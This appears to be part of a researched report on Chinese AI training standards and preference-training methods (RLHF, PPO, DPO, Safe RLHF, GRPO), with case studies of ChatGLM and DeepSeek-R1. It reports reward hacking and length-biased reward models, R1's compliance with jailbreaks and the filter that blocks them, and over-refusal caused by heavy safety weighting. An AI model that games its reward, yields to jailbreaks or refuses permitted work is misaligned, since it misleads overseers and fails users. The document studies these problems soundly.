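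The two companion standards conflict over harmful answers. Preference data for safety pair a better answer with a worse one, and in the annotation standard's piracy example, the worse answer introduces a list of download addresses. Under that standard, only the preferred answer has to be free of the listed risks. But the training-data standard requires filtering to leave no known risk content in any fine-tuning data, a term that covers all training after pre-training. Read literally, that rules out the harmful answers in such pairs. An assessor will presumably accept a harmful answer that the company has clearly marked as a negative example, though the text contains no such exception.

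A company can fail some items and still pass the assessment. In the annotation part of the national standard, two items are optional: safety rules that cover all 31 risks, and separate storage for safety data. The training-data standard has an optional check of prompts, labelled examples and answers distilled from another model for conflicts with human values or ethics. Leaving risks out of the safety rules would still be unwise, because the later test of the model's output covers all 31.

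### How the annotation standard changed

The annotation standard became easier to meet between SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), the draft, and the final text.

| | Draft, April 2024 | Final, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety examples | at least 30% | at least 3% |
| Recommended minimum for each risk | none | 200 examples |
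| Separation of roles | nobody may hold several roles in one task | labeller and reviewer must differ |
| Labelling platform | preferably Chinese-made | no preference |
| Human approval of each safety item | required | required |

For a set of one million examples, the recommended number of safety examples fell from 300,000 to 30,000. The new minimum of 200 examples per risk adds up to 6,200 across 31 risks, which is more than 3% of any set smaller than about 207,000. Neither figure is a strict requirement. The assessor looks at the share of safety examples, but the list of expected results doesn't give a number for it.

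The draft lists three state-backed institutes as its drafters. The final standard lists about forty organisations, including many of the developers that worked on the national standard, so the companies may have argued for the lower share of examples about dangerous questions. There was also a good technical reason for it, since training a model on a set with nearly a third of such examples could easily make it refuse harmless requests.

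The drafters also improved one of the examples, in which a tourist asks for an introduction to Beijing and the preferred answer is long and detailed. The worse answer was merely short in the draft, but in the final text it tells the tourist to go to Nanjing instead. A reward model trained on many pairs like the draft's might learn to score long answers higher regardless of their content.

### The cost of reviewing 100,000 safety examples

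Because a person must approve each safety example, the cost of review rises in proportion to the number of examples. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 examples. Assume that an annotator costs 15,000 yuan a month for 147 hours of work, as in the earlier budget, and can review 40 examples an hour or write six. A model can draft an answer for 0.02 yuan. Whether a person or a model writes the drafts, reviewers reject 4% of them, and people rewrite those and review them again.

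| Cost in yuan | People write the drafts | A model writes the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 1,701,000 | 2,000 |
| Review of every example | 255,000 | 255,000 |
| Rewriting and second review | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Total | 2,034,000 | 335,000 |

The first review takes 2,500 hours, or about 18 working days for a team of 20. If the developer could check one example in twenty, as it might with task data, review would cost about 13,000 yuan.

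Machine drafting removes most of the cost, and the first human review accounts for about three quarters of what remains, so to save more the developer has to make the set smaller. A set of 6,200 carefully chosen examples would cost about 21,000 yuan with machine drafts, and about 126,000 yuan even if people wrote everything. The rule therefore favours small, curated sets, or machine drafts that people approve. It also gives the developer a reason to screen the drafts with software before people review them, because a batch in which 10% of the items failed would be void.

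This cost matters more to small companies than to large ones. Another 255,000 yuan would make no difference to Zhipu's plans, but it would use up most of a month's budget for the hypothetical developer with 300,000 yuan a month to pay people. Developers who face no such rule also have reason to use machine drafts, because they are so much cheaper, so the main effect of the Chinese rule is to ensure that a person reads the result.

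When a company uses a model to generate training data, the training-data standard requires it to record the model's provider and version and when the data was produced, and to check for false information that the new model might learn. A developer who distils answers from an American model would thus have to keep a written record of doing so. Labelling tools built on generative AI must also comply with the laws on generative AI services, but it is unclear whether the company may therefore use only a filed model.

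The standard's definition of annotation includes automatic labelling, so a strict assessor could ask for a million human approvals if a model judge ranks a million pairs of answers for safety. A developer might avoid this by having the judge score answers during training, without building a labelled dataset, but nothing in the standard confirms that this is enough.

### Learning from users' conversations

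A popular chatbot collects far more realistic questions than annotators could invent. Before a company trains on them, it needs a record that the user authorised this. It must also tell users prominently that it collects what they type for training, and give them a convenient way to turn the collection off. If the switch is in a menu, it should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

This is an opt-out, and the standard does not require the setting to be off by default. The need for authorisation could make the rule much stricter, depending on what counts as authorisation. The standard does not define the term, so a company might try to rely on the user's acceptance of its terms of service. An assessor samples at least 10% of the user data, or at least 1,000 items, and every sampled item must have an authorisation record.

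The training-data standard requires the company to label each sample with the name of the service and a user identifier. It also recommends removing identifying details from personal information and separately storing the means of restoring them. The company can therefore hide users' identities from the people who work with the data, but it can't delete all trace of who wrote a conversation and still comply. This limits users' privacy, though it helps the company find a user's data when the user asks for its deletion.

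The user's permission may not be enough. Someone who complains about the barking dog may give the neighbour's name and address, and the neighbour has not consented. If the user adds that lack of sleep has made their depression worse, this is probably sensitive personal information, which requires separate consent. The assessor takes at least 4,000 random items from all the training data, and every item with personal information must have consent or another legal basis. On paper, the standard is less strict about other prohibited content, even incitement to subversion. Up to 160 of 4,000 items could contain such content and the data would still pass the manual check.

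Turning collection off affects only later conversations. The assessor confirms that the status has changed to "not collecting", but a user must make a separate request to delete older conversations. None of the clauses covers a model already trained on them. People with private problems also have more reason to opt out, so the remaining conversations may contain too few of the questions that a chatbot should handle most carefully.

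These duties are most burdensome for a company that wants its model to learn continuously from customers, as the system in one Chinese bank's patent does. Other companies can have annotators or a model invent similar customer conversations, which are less realistic but don't require users' consent.

### What officials can check

The introduction to the annotation standard gives an official view of the trade before the rules took effect. It warns that incomplete labelling rules, irregular staff management and unclear standards for checking could create new risks in the models. This is probably a fair description, since many of the drafting organisations build models themselves. The standard has clauses for annotators who work together in a closed area and for those who work elsewhere, which suggests both arrangements are common. A 2025 draft guideline on annotation compliance cites the standard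 and is for buyers of labelled data as well as producers, so buyers may start to write such requirements into contracts.

All of this describes how the work should be organised and is much weaker evidence of what annotators do. The wages and speeds in the cost example are assumptions. The annotation standard has no clause on pay, working hours or psychological support, although people who review safety data must read dangerous requests and, in preference data, dangerous answers.

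CSET doubted enforcement of the rules on personal data and copyright, and the approval rule has a similar weakness. The assessor checks that each safety example has a record of human approval but does not check, in this part of the assessment, how long the review took. A reviewer who clicked "approve" every five seconds would finish 100,000 examples in 139 hours, for about 14,000 yuan instead of 255,000. The labelling platform has to log who did what and when, so an official who compared the times would notice the pace.

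## Training on human preferences

Neither the Interim Measures nor the national standard requires developers to train on human preferences. The Chinese teams that published methods for doing so in 2023 and 2024 built on work that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these methods, which Zhipu and Tsinghua University used to train the models behind ChatGLM, Zhipu's free chatbot.

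### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned dialogue model, with the last layer, which picks the next word, replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, training lowers this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and the function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two replies' scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first reply. This follows a model of comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

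In the barking-dog example, the annotator prefers the answer about the building manager to the one about poison. The table shows the loss for this pair at three points in training, calculated from invented scores.

| Stage | Building manager | Poison | Gap | Probability for the preferred reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
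| Late | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 |

The more wrong the model is, the larger the correction. Its size is proportional to one minus the probability, so the early correction is about nine times as large as the late one.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would leave it unchanged, so the scores can drift during training. Hou and colleagues observed this drift and added a second term, the sum of the two squared scores, which keeps them near zero.

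### Maximising reward without drifting

The developer then trains the dialogue model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives reply $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability in the fine-tuned starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the trained model's replies, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the developer sets $\beta$ to 0.1 and a reply has become 20 times as likely as it was in the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward.

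The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for replies like the ones annotators compared. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a study by Fudan University and ByteDance, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 7 billion parameters under constraints that were too weak. Its reward rose, but people and GPT-4 found its answers no better. The replies grew longer and settled into fixed patterns that scored well.

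Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this stage, needs four models in memory.

| Model | Task | Changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | writes the replies | yes |
| Value model | predicts the reward still to come at each token | yes |
| Reward model | scores the finished reply | no |
| Reference model | supplies $\pi_0$ for the drift penalty | no |

In each round, the dialogue model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The algorithm compares the result with the value model's prediction to get an "advantage", $\hat A_t$, for each token. If the advantage is positive, the token worked out better than expected and the algorithm makes it more likely. It does this by maximising:

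$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not improve the training objective any further. This limits how much the model can change in one round, while the KL penalty limits drift over the whole run.

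This training takes a lot of computing power. If all four models have 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 256 gigabytes, not counting the working data for the two models being trained. Hou and colleagues needed 8 to 16 servers, each with eight A100 processors, for two or three days to train a model of this size. Generating the replies took more than 80% of the time.

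Zheng and colleagues tested the many small adjustments engineers make to PPO and combined the useful ones in a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the rewards, trains the value model before the main run, and mixes in some pre-training text so that the model keeps its general knowledge. They found the KL penalty critical to stability, though Anthropic had reported that a much smaller penalty had little effect. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to PPO, the model's command of language was badly damaged.

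On harmful prompts, human judges preferred the answers of the English model trained with PPO-max in 62% of comparisons and those of the fine-tuned model in 5%. On ordinary requests, the split was narrower, at 44% to 30%. The Chinese model also improved, but by less. When GPT-4 compared each model with ChatGPT on harmful prompts, the Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29% and the English model's from 45% to 24%. The Chinese reward model was trained on only 30,000 comparisons, 6,000 of them about harm, while the English one was trained on 160,000.

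### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes most of this machinery. It relies on a mathematical property of the objective above. For any reward function, the model that best satisfies the objective obeys

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share this constant, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore put the log-ratios into the pairwise loss in place of the scores:

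$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the building-manager reply five times as likely as it was at the start and the poison reply half as likely, the loss falls to 0.585 with $\beta$ at 0.1.

DPO needs only the dialogue model and its reference copy. It trains on stored pairs of replies, so the model doesn't have to generate any during training. But this also means the model gets no feedback on the replies it would currently produce. If a fault appears halfway through training and isn't in any of the stored pairs, it goes uncorrected.

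### How Zhipu trained ChatGLM

To choose prompts, Hou and colleagues sorted likely requests by intention, made sure each category had enough examples, and used a classifier to discard prompts that were unclear or impossible to answer, such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers. Annotators then saw a prompt with two replies and chose the better reply overall, considering both helpfulness and safety. A reply that mixed Chinese and English at random counted as less helpful, and one that could provoke controversy counted as less safe. The team discarded ties and circular preferences, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

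This produced 221,866 comparisons. The twenty annotators in the earlier budget example would take about ten months to produce as many and would cost about 3 million yuan.

People tend to prefer longer, well-organised answers, so a reward model can learn to favour length. Zheng and colleagues give a Chinese example, in which the reward model scored two replies to a question about the gymnast Zou Kai. It gave a longer reply with an invented birthplace and career a much higher score than a short, correct one.

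To counter this, Hou and colleagues grouped their pairs by the difference in length between the two replies. Within each group, they balanced the pairs won by the longer reply against those won by the shorter. If the longer reply won 600 of 1,000 pairs in a group, for example, dropping 200 of those 600 would leave 400 of each kind, and length would no longer predict the winner. But longer replies sometimes win because they are more complete, and balancing removes some of that evidence too.

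Scores also varied by task, so a high score for a poem did not mean the same as a high score for an arithmetic problem. The team therefore had the model write a reference reply to each prompt in advance, and rewarded new replies only for how much they outscored it.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse in some ways. After fine-tuning, the model gave its name as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON, a structured format that other programs read. A chat user might never notice this, but it would make the service unusable for an API customer. Hou and colleagues fixed these problems by continuing to train the model on a small set of human-written answers during RLHF.

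They compared PPO and DPO on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese, with GPT-4 marking the answers out of ten.

| ChatGLM version | AlignBench score | Average reply, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned only | 4.58 | 255 |
| with DPO | 4.80 | 428 |
| with PPO | 4.90 | 237 |
| 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned only | 6.37 | 306 |
| with DPO | 6.68 | 411 |
| with PPO | 6.75 | 380 |

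PPO beat DPO at both model sizes, but by so little that a company short of processors could reasonably choose DPO. The DPO tested was not quite the pure version, because the team still used a reward model to select the training pairs. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, which may explain part of the larger model's gain, but not the smaller model's gain from PPO, since those replies were the shortest of the three.

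Human judges compared the larger PPO model with its fine-tuned predecessor on 400 Chinese instructions. The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, lost 15% and tied the rest. It gained most in creative writing, where it won 40% and lost 8%, and barely improved in mathematics, where it won 16% and lost 14%. It also did well on programming, but those questions mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software. Preference training therefore improved what people enjoy in a chat much more than exact reasoning, so it suits a companion app better than a coding service.

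The reward model behind these gains agreed with human judgements only 65% of the time on a test set, where guessing would give 50%. Training can still work with such a weak signal because the errors partly cancel over many thousands of replies, as long as they are not all in the same direction. Length bias is dangerous because it pushes the errors in one direction, so they add up instead of cancelling.

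Annotators considered safety when they chose between replies, but neither evaluation had a category for it, so the published results do not show whether RLHF would have helped ChatGLM in a filing test.

Zhipu's general training now combines three kinds of reward, according to *GLM-5* (2026), the company's report on the flagship model it released that February: fixed rules, models that score a finished answer, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement. Expert human answers serve as examples of style, because models trained only on model-written text become wordy and formulaic. People previously chose between two machine-written replies, but now they write some replies themselves.

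Newer systems still use preference data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers still typically train generative reward models on pairwise labels. PPO also remains in use, at least in research, despite the spread of GRPO, which doesn't use a value model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls PPO the industry standard for RLHF.

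### When the labels are wrong

Much of a reward model's error comes from its training data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note that annotators agree with one another, or with the researchers, only about 60 to 70% of the time. This second Fudan study had a different industrial partner, the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, and used Anthropic's English preference data.

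Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs of replies in different random orders, then averaged the score gaps between the chosen and rejected replies. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even though they had trained on the annotator's label. The team then used GPT-4 to label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, but on only 16% of the 500 with the most negative. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but a difference this large suggests that the average gap does help identify bad labels.

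A reward model trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the data did worse than guessing. When the researchers reversed those labels, performance improved markedly. They also tried a gentler remedy, label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certain:

$$L_{\mathrm{LS}} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p)$$

$p$ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when $p$ is 90%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. Beyond that gap, training no longer pushes the scores apart, so one mistaken annotator has less influence.

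Cleaner labels also made PPO more stable, even without the KL penalty. The gains were larger on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to noisier labels in the harmful-prompt data. If the same is true in Chinese, companies preparing for filing would benefit most from this technique. But when software reverses a safety label, no person has approved the new one, so an assessor could reasonably ask for a second review.

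### Reward models for Chinese

Most public reward models were trained on English comparisons, many of them labelled by other models. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, introduces CheemsBench, a test of how well reward models judge Chinese text.

The test has 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 from real users. Each prompt comes with five replies from different models. Annotators ranked overlapping groups of three, and an algorithm combined the rankings, treating any circular preferences as ties. Each reward model gets two scores, the share of pairs it orders correctly and the share of prompts on which it orders every pair correctly.

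The table gives results for three models. RewardBench is a widely used English test.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pairs correct, public prompts | Pairs correct, user prompts | All pairs correct, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 84.6% | 64.0% | 72.7% | 30.0% |
| CheemsRM | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% | 43.1% |

Skywork's model was the best of those the team had not trained. Its fall from 94% to 75% may have causes other than language, since the two tests also differ in their questions and replies, and CheemsBench may simply be harder. Another experiment separates these causes better. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different preference datasets, starting each time from the same Qwen model, which handles Chinese well. The best English dataset, UltraFeedback, gave 74.8% on user prompts, while the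 best existing Chinese one gave 68.2%. A Chinese version of Anthropic's data did worse than the English original. So Chinese developers mainly lacked large, carefully made Chinese datasets, and training on the existing Chinese data would have produced worse reward models.

The team built CheemsPreference to fill that gap. It contains 27,861 prompts from real users. People labelled 3,260 of them, producing 37,618 comparisons, and GPT-4o supplied 332,370 comparisons across the whole set. The team then trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter contradictions out of GPT-4o's labels. They also balanced the data by length, much as Zhipu had done.

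Training on the human labels alone gave an overall score, averaged across the two kinds of mark, of 0.647. GPT-4o's unfiltered labels gave 0.549, though there were nearly nine times as many of them. Filtering and balancing GPT-4o's labels raised the score to 0.634, and combining them with the human labels raised it to 0.657. A small company could conclude that a few thousand carefully labelled prompts are more useful than a much larger number of machine labels. The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because the team labelled the test data by the same procedure. On RewardBench, the model trained on human labels alone scored below the best English models.

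CheemsBench measures general preferences in Chinese. A high score says little about how well a reward model would recognise the national standard's 31 risks.

### Separate scores for help and harm

ChatGLM's annotators had to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single choice. For the question about a poison that leaves no trace, one reply might be thorough but dangerous, while the other is safe but useless. Two sensible annotators could disagree about which is better overall even if they agreed on how helpful and how safe each reply was.

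*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method from Peking University, avoids this by having annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first mark each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks train a cost model, which scores harmful replies above zero and safe ones below zero.

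The developer then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward, $C$ the cost, and $d$ a safety margin that the developer chooses. In practice, the algorithm maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raising $\lambda$ when the replies are too harmful on average and lowering it once they are safe enough. The table, again with invented scores, shows why a fixed $\lambda$ causes problems.

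| Reply to the dog question | Reward | Cost | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a poison | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −17 |
| Suggests the building manager | 2 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Apologises and declines | −1 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 19 |

If training puts no weight on harm, an answer that helps with poison scores higher than an apology. Too much weight favors the apology and teaches the model to over-refuse. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as an adjustable weight.

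They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small English-language research model. On their own test prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

The case for separate questions is a little weaker than Dai and colleagues suggest. Their annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. But *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports only 62% and 61% agreement on the separate rankings in the group's larger dataset. Agreement was higher, at 82%, when annotators simply marked a reply as safe or unsafe.

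A model can also meet a limit on average cost while still giving some harmful replies. If nine replies have a cost of −2 and the tenth a cost of 8, the average is −1, which meets a limit of zero although one reply in ten is harmful. The margin $d$ helps, but a filing test counts unacceptable replies, and very safe ones do not offset them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and another, SafeDPO, that does not use reinforcement learning.

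### Did the rule produce the method?

Like the national standard, which separates task data from safety annotation data, Safe RLHF gives annotators separate instructions for usefulness and for harm. But the standard sorts whole examples by purpose, while Dai and colleagues had annotators rank the same pair of replies on both criteria.

The standard is very unlikely to have inspired the method, which came first. Dai and colleagues published in October 2023, four months before TC260 released its technical document and 18 months before the final national standard. Ji and colleagues had released data with separate rankings in July 2023, the same month the CAC issued the Interim Measures, and must have begun labelling earlier. A draft of the Measures had been public since April, so the general political mood could still have had some influence.

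The content of the research, though, suggests influences other than Chinese rules. Ji and colleagues took their 14 harm categories mainly from earlier research on language models and their prompts from English datasets, including Anthropic's. Their annotators had to be proficient in English. The categories include animal abuse, which would cover the poisoned dog, and "controversial topics, politics", but none for subverting the state or harming the nation's image. In the main text, Dai and colleagues say they separated helpfulness from harmlessness because the two goals conflict and annotators got confused, and they cite no Chinese rule. Anthropic had released separate data for the two goals in 2022.

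The Interim Measures evidently did not push every developer towards separate scores. ChatGLM was a public chatbot, and the Measures were already in force when Hou and colleagues described its training in 2024, but they still used a single merged preference.

This research may have influenced the standard, since its drafters would have known the work, but no document yet shows that anyone brought the idea to the committee.

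The standard could still make the method more attractive today. A company that keeps a separate cost model can retrain it when officials revise the list of risks, without changing the helpfulness scores. It can also limit the expensive human approval of safety data to the harm labels, if the assessor accepts that division.

The method would also create a legal problem, because its cost model has to learn from harmful replies. In the larger BeaverTails release, 55% of the labelled items are unsafe. The annotation standard allows a harmful reply as the rejected half of a pair, but Safe RLHF also learns from pairs in which both replies are harmful and one is worse. Even the preferred reply in such a pair contains a listed risk, so a company that strictly followed the standard would have to discard the pair.

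## Training with rules, model judges and checkable answers

Since ChatGLM, Chinese laboratories have automated much of the work of judging answers. Programs check math and code. For answers that programs cannot check, developers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

### Comparing each answer with its group

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), its report on a small mathematical model. GRPO estimates the expected reward from other answers to the same question, whereas PPO trains a value model to predict it.

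To see why this works, start with the direction in which training should change the model to raise its average reward on a question $q$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is an answer and $r(o)$ its reward. The algorithm can subtract any baseline $b$ from the reward without changing this average, as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer. The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one, so the extra term vanishes:

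$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline makes training less noisy, and the best simple choice is roughly the reward the model usually earns on that question. GRPO samples $G$ answers, takes their mean reward as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation to put easy and hard questions on a similar scale:

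$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

(The mean includes the answer's own reward, so it isn't quite independent of the answer, but this matters little in a large group.)

Suppose a user says the neighbour's dog barks for 12 minutes of every hour from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. and asks for the total. The correct answer is 84 minutes. The model answers four times, and a program gives each correct answer one point.

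| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.5) | Divided by standard deviation (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 minutes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 72 minutes | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 96 minutes | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 84 minutes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the algorithm then applies the same clipping as PPO. If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and each wrong answer's −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been right, or all wrong, the rewards would have been identical and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

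In the earlier example of four models with 32 billion parameters each, dropping the value model cuts the memory for weights from 256 to 192 gigabytes. It also removes the need for the working data used to train that model. If a program replaces the reward model too, the memory for weights falls to 128 gigabytes.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, gives another reason to drop the value model. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is very hard to predict from a half-finished answer. In the team's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it after tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less computation and less tuning. Some of the saved computation is used to generate more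 answers per question, 64 for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.

The DeepSeekMath experiments also suggest a limit to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning made the model's majority vote over several attempts more accurate, but did not improve its chance of getting at least one attempt right. The training apparently made the model more consistent at finding answers it could already find. If this holds for safety, a developer can reinforce a tactful reply that the model sometimes gives, but may need written examples to teach one that it never gives.

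### What rules can and cannot reward

Guo and colleagues first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, with no example answers and no reward model. A program rewarded it when its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known solution or its code passed tests. The model received a second reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

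The run had 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. If each annotator could read 40 an hour, the 20 annotators from the earlier budget would need almost four years. A reward model could have scored the answers, but Guo and colleagues ruled this out for reasoning tasks because the dialogue model learned to exploit reward models in large training runs.

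But R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and did badly on general writing. To train R1 itself, the team had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The team had a commercial motive, since users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking in the first person. The team warns that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

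DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced coding performance but stopped the model from mixing languages. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result.

### R1's rewards for helpfulness and safety

The team trained two reward models for ordinary requests. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by DeepSeek's V3 model instead of annotators. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because model judges tend to favour a particular position. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers.

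At the rates assumed in the earlier budget, annotators would have charged about 900,000 yuan for 66,000 usable comparisons. Four machine judgements of each pair, at an assumed 0.02 yuan per judgement, would cost about 5,300 yuan, plus the cost of judging the pairs the team discarded.

R1's safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under internal guidelines. It scores each answer on its own, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scores only the final summary. Users can read R1's reasoning, so a refusal in the summary would be little use if the reasoning had already given the harmful information.

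DeepSeek put each general prompt in either the helpfulness set or the safety set and applied only that set's reward. A bare apology in reply to a safety prompt could therefore score as well as useful advice if the safety model rated both safe. Peking University's Safe RLHF instead scores every reply for both helpfulness and safety.

The second round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, but the team used these preference rewards only in the last 400. When it used them for longer, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to give answers that score well but aren't what people want.

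The final round still seems to have made R1 much better at conversation. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. But GPT-4 grades that test, and V3 had selected the training pairs using ArenaHard's judging format, so R1 was trained on something very close to the test. Human votes are better evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

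### How safe was R1 without its filter?

DeepSeek's public service had a separate risk-control system that was not included with R1's downloadable weights. Software compared each conversation with a list of keywords and sent any matching conversations to V3, together with 11 safety standards. If V3 found a violation, the system could withdraw the answer.

For its in-house test, the team wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. The team then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training.

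| Share of answers | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
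| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

R1's raw output was less safe than V3's, although both started from the same pre-trained model. Training for reasoning apparently weakened safety, or DeepSeek did too little to restore it. R1 almost always complied with jailbreaks, but the filter caught most of what it wrote. Filtering also made refusals of direct questions about five times as common.

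Without the service's filter, the R1 model gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal behaviour, more than V3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o or Claude. With the filter, the rate was 6.6%. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model as exceptionally good at handling these questions, but that is true only of the filtered service.

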